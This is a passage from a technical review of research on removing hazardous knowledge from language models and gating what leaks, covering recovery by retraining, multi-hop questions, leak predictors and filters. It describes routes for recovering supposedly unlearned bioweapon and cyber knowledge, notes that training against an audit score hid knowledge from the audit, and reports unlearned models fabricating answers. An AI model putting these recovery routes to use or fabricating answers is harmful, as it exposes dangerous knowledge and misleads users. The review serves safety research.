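In 2024 this was a large advance. The three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B left biology accuracy at 43.8% or higher and lowered MMLU scores by 6.9 to 17.4 points. But RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain loss used ordinary text from Wikipedia, so it did little to protect subjects close to the hazardous ones.

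The evidence that RMU had removed the knowledge was weaker. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could barely pick out the right answers. An automated jailbreak that succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps still failed on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, but Li and colleagues tried it on only one question per subject. They conceded that RMU, which changes just three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

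### Retraining on some facts to look for others

Deeb and Roger began with a strict definition of removal. For example, information about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 is completely removed if training and unlearning the model in a world where the other answer is true would make no predictable difference to its weights. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning process, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

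Researchers can't directly check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model, so they built a test that approximates this. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years in which Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and Pac-Man came out. They unlearned all of the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and measured its accuracy on the other 157.

If the unlearning had erased the 157 facts, learning the date of Pac-Man couldn't bring back the date of the coronation. But retraining might make all the facts accessible again if the model still stored them behind some general block. Earlier tests measured how quickly a model relearned the same facts, so they could not distinguish recovering stored facts from learning them again.

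The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. The model had learned three of the sets of facts in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger made up a fourth set, random people's birthdays, and taught it to the model by fine-tuning. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. For the main results, they kept only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

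They defined the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Retraining still recovered the dates when they applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the material it was meant to preserve fell to 25%.

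The recovery rate somewhat overstates the recovery because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 60%, a model that only guesses would have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean that about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing returned.

### How far to trust the test

The birthdays are important because they show that the test for hidden knowledge can come back negative. The model had known nearly all of them before unlearning, but after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. That is close to the 31% that Deeb and Roger got by retraining a model that had never learned the birthdays. An early version of the dataset had seemed to show recovery, but it accidentally gave some people two birthdays. After correcting it, Deeb and Roger warned that tests on facts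 added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more thorough than it is, though they had only one such dataset.

They also checked the test on a model they knew still contained the knowledge. They trained the first half of the network's layers on birthdays, froze those layers, and unlearned by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues.

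Even so, a low score after retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. If a method hid each fact behind a separate block, removing some blocks would leave the others in place. The test is also of little use for skills such as writing code, because nobody can divide them into hundreds of unrelated facts.

Another weakness is that the facts may not be independent of one another. For the birthdays, a model that had never seen them served as a control, but no such model exists for facts from pretraining. Retraining on WMDP questions could also teach a model how to take the test. This could raise its score substantially, since O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology. The dates are better evidence because the answer options are four years written as numbers, so their length gives no clue.

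Multiple-choice scores may also exaggerate recovery because a model that can pick the right option but not explain it is less useful to an attacker than its score suggests. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a later project on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, found large gains in WMDP biology scores after several interventions. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised the RMU version from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. But gains varied by method, and one version gained only 5.2 points. When two of the models explained answers that another intervention had corrected, only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the right answer. Some of this was lasting damage from unlearning, since only 60% to 63% of explanations did so even for answers that had been right all along.

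Deeb and Roger note that their test may demand more than safety requires, since safety may require only that knowledge be hard enough to reach. This is the objection that matters most for gating. They defend the stricter standard because resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure and researchers have overestimated it before. That seems right for a developer who publishes weights, but the test is closer to a worst case for one who serves the model through an API.

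### Where the knowledge stays

If unlearning hides facts, some mechanism should be hiding them, and RMU's is the easiest to see. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the activations of Zephyr-7B before and after RMU and found that hazardous prompts set off a large burst of meaningless signal at the layer RMU had targeted. Suppressing the burst made the model coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. The rest was not recovered, so RMU seems to do some deeper damage too.

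Qian and colleagues proposed their shared inhibitor to explain the results of Deeb and Roger. For three groups of material, A, B and C, their layered method first unlearns A while protecting B and C, then unlearns A and B while protecting C, and finally unlearns all three. This should give A its own inhibitor that survives when someone retrains the model on B or C.

The experiment used Zephyr-7B with WMDP. After ordinary RMU, retraining on group C raised accuracy on A to 43%. After the layered version, accuracy on A reached only 26%, about the level of guessing. The layered version did not protect C from retraining on A, which brought accuracy on C to 45% after ordinary RMU and 50% after the layered version. A stronger form of retraining also weakened the protection of A, raising accuracy on A to 36% in the layered model and 50% in the ordinary one. With SimNPO, another unlearning method,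 the protection was weaker but worked in both directions.

These results fit the inhibitor account, because changing the order of unlearning changed which facts came back, but they don't locate an inhibitor inside Zephyr-7B. The practical lesson for developers is to unlearn the most dangerous material first. However, the method needs more computation and careful tuning at each stage, and it becomes harder as the number of groups grows.

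Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* that unlearning mainly changes a few "cover layers" that block the output, while the knowledge survives in the parameters of the other layers. Their remedy, KUnBR, first applies an unlearning method called gradient difference. It then measures how strongly the forget loss responds to the weights in each block of layers to estimate which blocks hold the most unwanted knowledge. It moves each of those blocks into a copy of the original model, which has no cover layers, unlearns the block again with everything else frozen, and moves it back.

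They ran the Deeb and Roger test on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The figures below are Llama's accuracies, in percent, on the held-out facts after unlearning and then after retraining. The original model scored 65.6% on WMDP and 63.2% on the dates. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answers to be forgotten as examples to avoid.

| Method | WMDP | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.2 → 66.8 | 25.9 → 50.6 |
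| Gradient difference | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 |
| RMU | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.2 → 68.3 |
| Incorrect answers | 26.2 → 52.2 | 18.3 → 65.8 |
| NPO | 35.6 → 58.4 | 26.5 → 67.7 |
| KUnBR | 29.2 → 38.8 | 25.9 → 36.0 |

Several scores after retraining are higher than the original model's, which suggests that retraining also improves test-taking. Even allowing for that, the older methods left most of the knowledge in place, as Deeb and Roger had found. The two papers disagree on the birthdays. Guo and colleagues recovered 80% accuracy after gradient difference, but that method had only lowered accuracy to 65%.

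KUnBR did much better. Removing the step that moves blocks raised its WMDP score after retraining from 38.8% to 62.4%, which supports the idea that something outside those blocks had been shielding them from unlearning. The advantage was smaller on Zephyr-7B, where WMDP accuracy returned to 42.7%, against 56.7% for RMU. It also depended on the size and number of blocks, since some choices let accuracy on the dates return to 50%. The cover-layer account is literally true of RMU, which trains only three layers, but the evidence for it is less direct for gradient methods, which can change every layer.

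### Indirect questions

In the experiments so far, the attacker has had to change the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), by a different team from the one behind layered unlearning, tested whether questions alone could reach forgotten facts. For example, a model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still answer when asked which continent his country is on. That question is multi-hop, meaning that its answer depends on linking two or more facts.

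They built multi-hop questions from general facts in Wikidata and from the Harry Potter books, using six patterns of reasoning. One links facts in a chain, as in the Tom Cruise example. Another eliminates alternatives until one remains, and a third works backwards from a false consequence. GPT-4o wrote the questions without naming the linking fact, and they then used language models to filter out questions that were ambiguous or didn't need every step.

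They applied six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. They measured forget quality as

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

A forget quality of 22% means the model still gets 78% as many questions right as before. The researchers then tried three ways to recover facts that seemed forgotten. Two change the prompt or how the model samples its answers, and the third changes the weights. The table gives the results, in percent, for gradient ascent and RMU. The last column covers direct questions and the two recovery methods that don't change the weights.

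| Method and model | Forget quality, direct questions | Forget quality, six indirect types | Forgotten answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama 8B | 72.0 | 33.3 to 88.6 | 42.4 and 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, Qwen 14B | 29.3 | 7.4 to 84.0 | 18.0 and 8.6 |
| Gradient ascent, Qwen 32B | 17.6 | 17.6 to 55.5 | 82.6 and 95.0 |
| RMU, Llama 8B | 22.0 | 6.8 to 87.9 | 73.5 and 59.2 |
| RMU, Qwen 14B | 17.7 | 10.8 to 31.5 | 32.1 and 35.5 |
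| RMU, Qwen 32B | 50.7 | 29.5 to 49.4 | 33.7 and 28.9 |

The question pattern on which removal works worst depends on the method. Gradient ascent did worst on elimination questions with all three models, though it did equally badly on direct questions with the largest. Some newer methods did well on elimination questions but failed on backward reasoning. A developer who tests only direct questions and simple chains can therefore miss the worst leaks. Recovery was also often easier for indirect questions than for direct ones.

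No method did well on forgetting, resistance to recovery and general ability together. On Llama, a recent method, PALU, limited recovery to at most 12.9%, but it halved the model's score on a test of reasoning. RMU kept 99.2% of that score but resisted recovery poorly. Qian and colleagues also report a forget quality of 93% for PALU, which is hard to reconcile with the range of −26% to 81% in their main results for the same model.

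Some of the apparent leaks may be lucky guesses. There are few continents, a name alone can suggest the right one, and an elimination question narrows the options further. Forget quality does not correct for guessing. Language models also wrote and judged the questions, which were all in English. The variation between patterns is probably more reliable than any single figure.

### How much is left to guard

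A developer deciding on a gate needs to know what share of hazardous questions the model could still answer. This can be roughly estimated by correcting for guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Zephyr-7B scored 59.2% on WMDP originally, 24.8% after RMU and 56.7% after retraining, which means it knew about 46%, 0% and 42% of the answers. A developer who looked only at the score after RMU would see no knowledge left to gate, but after retraining there is almost as much as before removal.

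Which recovery rate applies depends on the user's access to the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the gate, so a high recovery rate in that case is a reason not to rely on unlearning, but it doesn't support gating. The high rate also applies to a customer who can fine-tune through an API, but there the gate still works. The result with mathematics problems suggests that such a customer might even restore hazardous knowledge by accident, so checking their training data can't replace the gate.

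Ordinary API users can't retrain the model, so their leak rate should lie between the two. The best guide is the recovery results that required no change to the weights, but these range from 9% to 95% in the table above, which is far too wide to use in the formula for joint failure. They do show that a low WMDP score can't be treated as a low leak rate. They also put real unlearning closer to the case where a gate helped most, in which determined attackers regain what legitimate users have lost.

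The results also may not hold for the leading commercial models, which are much more capable than the models in these experiments, whose sizes range from 7 to about 47 billion parameters. The benchmark shows no consistent trend with size. As the models grew, forget quality on direct questions fell steadily for gradient ascent, but for RMU it was highest on the largest model. Better reasoning could make multi-hop leaks more common, since a stronger model can link more facts, but these experiments don't isolate that effect.

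None of the experiments put a gate in front of the model, so they measure how often the model leaks but not how often a gate would miss those leaks. The multi-hop questions give some cause for concern because they are designed not to mention the forgotten fact. An input classifier that looks for the forbidden subject could let through the questions on which unlearning fails. An output classifier might also miss the leak if the answer is only the name of a continent. Testing a gate on direct questions could then make its failures look independent of the unlearning's failures, even if the gate misses the worst of them.

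## Experiments on predicting which queries will leak

Researchers have tried to predict leaks from the wording of the question, from the model's activations, and from the answer as the model writes it. Predictors seem to work better the later they score the query.

### Scoring a prompt by its connections

Shah and colleagues began with the idea from psychology that recalling one thing activates others connected to it, so a well-connected memory is easier to reach and harder to erase. They call this connectedness "entanglement" in a language model. Their Harry Potter graph covers all seven books and has 1,296 characters, places, objects and events, with 35,922 links weighted by how often the linked pair appears in the same chapter. Their graph of US senators from 2000 to 2010 has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links.

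They calculated nine measures of entanglement for each prompt, and only one predicted correct answers independently of the others:

score = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

The sum covers every entity n in the prompt, where freq(n) is the number of times n appears in the prompt and hops(n) is the number of steps in the graph from n to the nearest anchor (one of the most prominent entities). A prompt with one mention each of an anchor and a minor character two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. Calculating the score doesn't require running the model. The formula must be incomplete, though, because each mention adds at most 1, yet Shah and colleagues report that rephrasing one prompt raised its score from 1.37 to 71.2. They may have rescaled the score.

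The experiment used 300 prompts on each subject, and GPT-4 wrote three persuasive versions of each, for a total of 1,200 prompts per subject. Four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered every prompt before unlearning and after unlearning with each of two methods. This produced 28,800 responses, a third of them from models that hadn't unlearned anything. Other language models judged how factual each response was.

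One method, WHP, trains the model to continue unwanted prompts with generic text. The other, GA+KL, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other text. The average correlations between a prompt's score and factual recall were:

| Condition | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

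The sign of the correlation changed after GA+KL for all four models on both subjects, so the best-connected facts, which had been the easiest to recall, became the least likely to survive. Shah and colleagues think that WHP overrides the answer but leaves the fact in place, whereas gradient ascent damages parameters that many facts share, which hurts well-connected facts most. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the parameters directly. The correlations are also fairly weak, since a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in recall.

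To test whether entanglement causes the difference, they reworded 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject to move their scores in the opposite direction. They used a measure of similarity in meaning to check that the prompts still asked the same thing. Factual recall changed as follows:

| Change in score | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
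| Lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

All four results moved in the direction the correlations predict, but by much more than expected from such weak correlations. However, the higher-scoring versions also contained more facts about the subject, which a model could repeat. Because the judges rated the whole response, this repetition would count as recall. This could explain the WHP results but not the GA+KL results, where adding facts to the prompt made the responses less factual.

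### What the predictor would do as a gate

Shah and colleagues then trained a predictor on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping all versions of a prompt in the same split. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen leak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-leak. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. The best version reached 0.834. A simpler version reached 0.69 when trained on Harry Potter and tested on senators, and 0.65 the other way round, so what it had learned only partly carried over to a new subject.

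Even an imperfect ranking can help with the proposed triage before unlearning, since developers can use it to direct more intensive methods to the facts most likely to leak. A live gate is more demanding because it has to allow or block every query.

The AUC gives a rough idea of how such a gate would perform if we assume that the scores of leaking and non-leaking queries follow normal distributions with equal variance. Then

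AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.834 gives d ≈ 1.37. To catch 95% of leaks, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the average leak, which puts it 0.27 below the average non-leak. About 61% of non-leaking queries score above that point.

| AUC | Non-leaking queries flagged when the gate catches 95% of leaks | Leaks caught when the gate flags 1% of non-leaking queries |
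|---|---|---|
| 0.834 (familiar subject) | 61% | 17% |
| 0.69 (new subject, senators) | 83% | 5% |
| 0.65 (new subject, Harry Potter) | 86% | 4% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 hazardous queries, 200 of which leak, the best version would block 190 leaks and about 486 other queries. Blocking all 1,000 would stop only ten more leaks. These figures would change somewhat if the real scores aren't normally distributed, but a predictor with an AUC of 0.834 is unlikely to block nearly all leaks without also blocking many other queries.

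The figure of 0.834 probably also overstates how well the predictor would work in a gate. Its inputs included the unlearning method, the model size and the subject, and it could do well partly by learning that untouched models recall more than unlearned ones. A gate protects one model at a time, so the method and size are the same for every query and can't help distinguish queries that leak from those that don't. Single entanglement measures had an AUC of about 0.51 on the pooled data, though the change of sign between methods must have lowered that figure. For one model with a leak rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68 under the same assumption. The gate would then have to flag about 84% of non-leaking queries to catch 95% of leaks.

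That leak rate is realistic here because factual recall after unlearning averaged 13% to 31%, depending on the method and subject. But every prompt was about a forgotten subject, so the study didn't measure how often the gate would flag ordinary queries.

### Forecasts for whole models and single facts

The model's activations might reveal more about which queries will leak than the wording of the prompt does. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the knowledge in the model's hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traces can predict which knowledge will return.

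Their measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the target words. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates which words the activations in the middle and later layers would lead to at the output. The target counts as accessible if one of its words is among the top ten at any layer and position they examined, even though the model's answer doesn't contain it. If A is the share of such questions on which the target is accessible, then

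J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_clean) / (A_original − A_clean)

The clean model was never trained on the forgotten authors. A score of 0 means the unlearned model is like the clean one, and a score of 1 means it is like the original.

Song and colleagues audited 398 public models produced by applying eight unlearning methods to TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn about fictitious authors and then unlearn some of them. In 85% of cases, the target was more accessible than in the clean model, and the median score was 0.69. Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, much as Deeb and Roger had done with dates and birthdays.

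J-Access predicted how much a model would recover, with a correlation of 0.45 among models unlearned by the same method, and 0.71 when the target words included the content of answers as well as authors' names. The correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed a basic test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would be most likely to deploy.

The forecast was close to useless for single facts. The version of the score chosen in advance had an AUC of 0.504, and the best version had 0.555. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed above, a gate with an AUC of 0.555 would have to flag about 93% of the harmless cases to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Even the model's probability for the correct answer before retraining had an AUC of only 0.582.

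Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts, much like the shared inhibitor proposed to explain the layered unlearning results. If so, the retraining mostly determines which facts return.

These findings don't directly contradict the entanglement predictor, because J-Access forecasts what returns after retraining, while Shah and colleagues predict what a model will answer without retraining, which matters more for ordinary API users. But the findings show that a score can separate weak models from strong ones and still fail to separate one query from another. The AUC of 0.834 reflects both abilities, so a developer should ask for the AUC on a single unlearned model before using the predictor as a gate.

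Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, estimate how completely a model has unlearned each training example by comparing its response with those of the original model and a model never trained on that example. The method is for auditing after removal and starts from the training example itself, whereas a gate has only the user's question, which may be worded quite differently.

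A developer could also train the model to lower its leak score. When Song and colleagues did this, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had hidden the knowledge from the audit without removing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports better results from training against probes, including stronger resistance to relearning and jailbreaks, so the outcome may depend on the probe and the training method. A gate shouldn't rely on a score that the model has been trained to lower unless someone has checked that the score still predicts leaks.

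### A score designed for abstaining

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) propose a gate that would run while the model is in use in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. Their audit compares activations from the original and unlearned models and measures how well each reveals whether a question belongs to the forget set, the data the developer wants removed. It counts information found only in the original model as unlearned knowledge and information found in both as residual knowledge. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, they estimated 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 after retraining from scratch without the data.

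The estimates are rough. Under the equations behind them, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for a given original model, but the total was 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU. The low estimate of residual knowledge for RMU also doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, since retraining recovered most of it in other experiments.

The gate uses a simple probe on each model. Let p₁ be the probability that the query belongs to the forget set according to the probe on the original model, and p₂ the same for the unlearned model. The risk score is

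risk = ½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

It is high when both probabilities are high and close together. Goel and colleagues give three examples:

| Query | p₁ | p₂ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an author the model should remember | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| About a forgotten author, unlearning worked | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| About a forgotten author, unlearning failed | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The system abstains when the risk is above a threshold, and a threshold of 0.48 worked best in tests. If the probe on the original model is certain, the system abstains when p₂ exceeds 0.60.

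With RMU, abstaining raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, while general usefulness fell from 0.51 to 0.49. Forget quality measures how closely the system behaves like a model trained without the forgotten data. A simpler gate that abstained when the model was uncertain raised forget quality only to 0.77. This supports the idea that a model can be confident about knowledge it was supposed to lose. But the paper reports overall usefulness instead of a false-positive rate, and its tests used fictitious authors, so it's unclear how many of the virology student's questions a similar gate would block.

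The probes detect whether a question resembles the forget set, which is not quite the same as whether the model can answer it. The near-zero result for the retrained model suggests that the residual measure captures more than the question's subject, but a direct test would compare the score with the model's answers.

The gate also needs the original model to process every query, which adds computation and means keeping a copy that still has the unwanted knowledge. The developer has to protect that copy from theft if the knowledge is dangerous, and keeping it could defeat the purpose of deleting personal data.

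### Checking the answer as the model writes it

A predictor has more information once the model starts answering. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) trained a small classifier to read a model's reasoning and final answer sentence by sentence. When the classifier finds a leak, the system cuts the text at that point and steers the model towards saying that it doesn't know, without changing the model's parameters.

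The classifier flagged at least one sentence for each of 400 questions about fictitious authors, and no forgotten answers leaked. It flagged nothing for questions the model was supposed to answer. A lower threshold produced false positives, and a threshold above 0.9 missed many leaks. The classifier had learned from the model's reasoning on the same forget set, which makes the test easier than real use. New questions that combined several forgotten facts are a better test. The final answers to these still didn't leak, though some forgotten information appeared in the reasoning.

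Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *ST2U*, check the activations at every token instead. Their system, ST²U, learns from pairs of texts, one with the restricted details and one without. It then scores each hidden state z by

risk(z) = log d_F(z) − log d_S(z)

where d_F is how common states like z are in the restricted texts and d_S how common they are in the sanitised ones. A state three times as common in restricted text scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the score passes a threshold, the system moves the hidden state back towards the safe side and the model continues writing.

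One correction often isn't enough, because the model can return to the restricted subject a few sentences later, which Chen and colleagues call re-entry. ST²U therefore keeps a short summary of its earlier corrections and uses it to guide later ones. With ST²U, re-entry occurred in 14% to 20% of tests, compared with 30% to 59% for other methods that intervene while the model is running. Without the summary, the rate on WMDP rose from 14% to 38% for Llama-3.1-8B.

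The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that a risk score can be useful. When the system corrected every token regardless of risk, average accuracy on WMDP biology and cybersecurity rose from 29% to 42%, re-entry rose to 47%, and the MMLU score fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. Intervening selectively therefore suppressed more of the restricted knowledge and preserved more of the rest.

The full system still lowered the MMLU score by about four points from the original 64.4%, and responses took 2.21 times as long. A re-entry rate of 14% would also be far too high for the most dangerous information. Chen and colleagues say they aim to suppress data during use, not delete it from the parameters. Neither they nor Maccoby and Wang put their detector in front of an unlearned model, so the results don't show how much a detector would add to removal.

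### Changes in wording and removal method

Rephrasing a query can change a score based on it, which is reasonable if the chance of a leak changes too, as it did in the rewording test. But Shah and colleagues found that persuasive framing affected recall even after they accounted for entanglement. With one framing, recall of facts about senators in the largest WHP model rose from 30% to 49%. A gate calibrated on plain questions would underestimate the risk from such prompts.

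Indirect questions cause a similar problem. The entanglement score counts only the entities a prompt names, so after WHP a multi-hop question that leaves out the linking fact could get a low score even if the model can work out the answer. Qian and colleagues note that their benchmark does not test questions that involve reasoning in other languages, and a graph built from English names might miss some of those.

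The change of sign between unlearning methods is harder to manage. If a developer sets up the gate for a WHP model, where high scores mean more risk, and later switches to GA+KL, the gate would do worse than guessing. At a correlation of −0.20 and a leak rate of 20%, the AUC would be about 0.36, so a randomly chosen leak would score lower than a randomly chosen non-leak 64% of the time.

Reversing the score fixes the ranking but would also mark unrelated questions as high risk. A question about cooking, for example, scores zero because it names no wizards or senators, and zero would now mean high risk. The developer would need a content classifier to identify the subject before applying the leak score. Shah and colleagues tested only two unlearning methods, neither of them RMU, so developers can't assume which direction the score should take for other methods.

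The developer can find out by giving test questions to the new model and marking its answers. They would need to repeat this after every change to the model, including changes unrelated to removal. They then have direct evidence of which test questions leak, so the predictor is useful only if it generalises to untested questions.

### What a block can reveal

A list of prompts ranked by leak risk would help attackers as well as developers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this but expect defenders to gain more, because defenders can act before release, while attackers can already try persuasive prompts on the live model. This argument is stronger for a score that the developer keeps internal than for one that controls access in a public service.

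Each decision by a live gate gives the user some information. A block from an accurate leak predictor suggests that the model still has the answer, so an attacker can learn which queries might be worth more effort. A block from a content classifier reveals less, because it suggests only that the subject is sensitive, and the model may know nothing about it. The developer can reduce the risk from the predictor by using the same refusal for other blocked queries, limiting repeated attempts and keeping the scores private, but users will still be able to compare blocked questions with answered ones.

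Refusals can also reveal what the developer removed. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) measures whether an outsider can tell from a response that a question belonged to the forget set. The test counts refusal-like responses as one sign, but it also looks for other kinds of abnormal output, so bad answers can reveal the removal too. For personal data, a distinctive refusal could reveal that somebody had asked for deletion.

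### Fabricated answers after unlearning

Abstaining also avoids fabricated answers, which leak rates don't measure. An unlearned model often makes up an answer when it can't recall the real one. In experiments by Maccoby and Wang, a model unlearned with gradient ascent on the largest forget set still leaked on 81% of questions and fabricated about 95% of its remaining answers. With two related methods, more than 92% of the non-leaking answers on the two larger sets were also fabricated.

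Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that models unlearned with RMU refused or expressed uncertainty on only 1.36% of hazardous biology questions. In one example, a model invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A user who believed a false description of a drug could be worse off than one who got no answer. *BLADE* (2026) similarly argues for obviously meaningless output, which at least shows that the knowledge is missing.

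Not everyone counts these answers as a failure of unlearning. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that unlearning usually aims to match a model that never saw the data, and such a model may also make things up. That standard is fair for checking whether a developer has removed someone's data, but it is less helpful to the virology student, who gets a confident wrong answer either way.

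Developers can train the model itself to admit ignorance, but the results are uneven. After Gu and colleagues added this training to RMU, the model declined 63% of forgotten questions when first asked, but only 26% both then and after a follow-up. When they applied their own method, ReVa, on top of another unlearning method, the figures were 64% and 63%. Training a model to refuse can also affect its answers on related subjects. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model trained to answer "No idea" refused or broke down on 4.2% of related questions that it should have answered, with rates from 0.5% to 9.0% by topic.

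A gate could refuse consistently without this extra training, but a good leak predictor would make it refuse the wrong questions for this purpose. It would block queries that the model can answer correctly and allow those where the model has lost the fact and may invent one. In the examples from Goel and colleagues, the question about the successfully forgotten author scores only 0.12, so the system answers it. The 61% of non-leaking queries that the entanglement predictor would flag may therefore include many whose answers the user is better off without.

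The gate has to cover the whole forgotten subject, whether or not the model still knows the facts, to spare users fabricated answers. The probe on the original model could do this by itself, since it gave high probabilities for both forgotten authors. A content classifier could also do it and wouldn't need a copy of the original model. Either would also hide which facts remain, because the system would refuse all questions on the subject in the same way. However, users would lose any correct and harmless answers that the model could still give.

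Even a gate that covers the whole removed subject would miss damage to the model's other knowledge. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) shows several unlearning methods producing fluent but false answers to questions outside the forget set, including invented book titles and a wrong country. A leak gate isn't designed to flag those questions, so the developer has to find and repair the damage in the model.

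## Experiments that compare filters with removal and combine them

Since 2024, several teams have tested filters and removal on the same benchmarks. The filters often match or beat unlearning, but nearly all of these tests use plain questions from users who don't try to bypass the filter. Few experiments combine a filter with removal, and the most thorough study of layered safeguards combines two kinds of weight changes.

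### Prompts and filters as baselines

In 2024, Thaker and colleagues tested whether getting good scores on unlearning benchmarks requires retraining a model. They tried simple prompts and filters on three benchmarks without changing the model's weights.

On the first benchmark, GPT-4 reads a model's answers to 300 questions about Harry Potter and grades how familiar the model seems with the books. Thaker and colleagues put an instruction before every question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known them. This halved the familiarity score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. On the larger Llama-2-13B, the instruction lowered the score more than those 20 steps did, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than every fine-tuned model in the comparison. Prompting seems to work better on models that are better at following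 instructions. But the instruction also reduced Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 58% to 19%, compared with 56% after fine-tuning.

The same approach had no effect on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. Thaker and colleagues therefore added an output filter, which read each answer and withheld it if it concerned an author on the forget list. The table gives two accuracies for each filter: the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined, and the percentage of other questions that it answered correctly.

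| Filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Search for the author's name | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

When the list had ten names, users of the prompted Llama filter got correct answers to only a tenth of the permitted questions. Training a small classifier on top of the same model largely fixed this. A plain search for names did about as well as GPT-4, because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of how filters handle questions that omit the name, such as the multi-hop questions on which unlearning often fails.

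WMDP required a different kind of filter because its answers are single letters, and an output filter can't distinguish a harmful "B" from a harmless one. Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to check whether each question was about a subject such as biology or computing and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question seemed too advanced, the system prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table compares this filter's scores with published scores for two unlearning methods, RMU and the older SSD.

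| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Prompt only | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 64.0 |

The filter suppressed about as much hazardous knowledge as SSD and did far less damage, but it was 16 points worse than RMU on hazardous biology. It is therefore "comparable to fine-tuning" only when compared with SSD, the weaker method. In neighbouring subjects the filter did better than RMU, preserving nearly all of the virology that RMU had lost. This would help virology students, but the filter's weaker suppression of hazardous biology would also help attackers.

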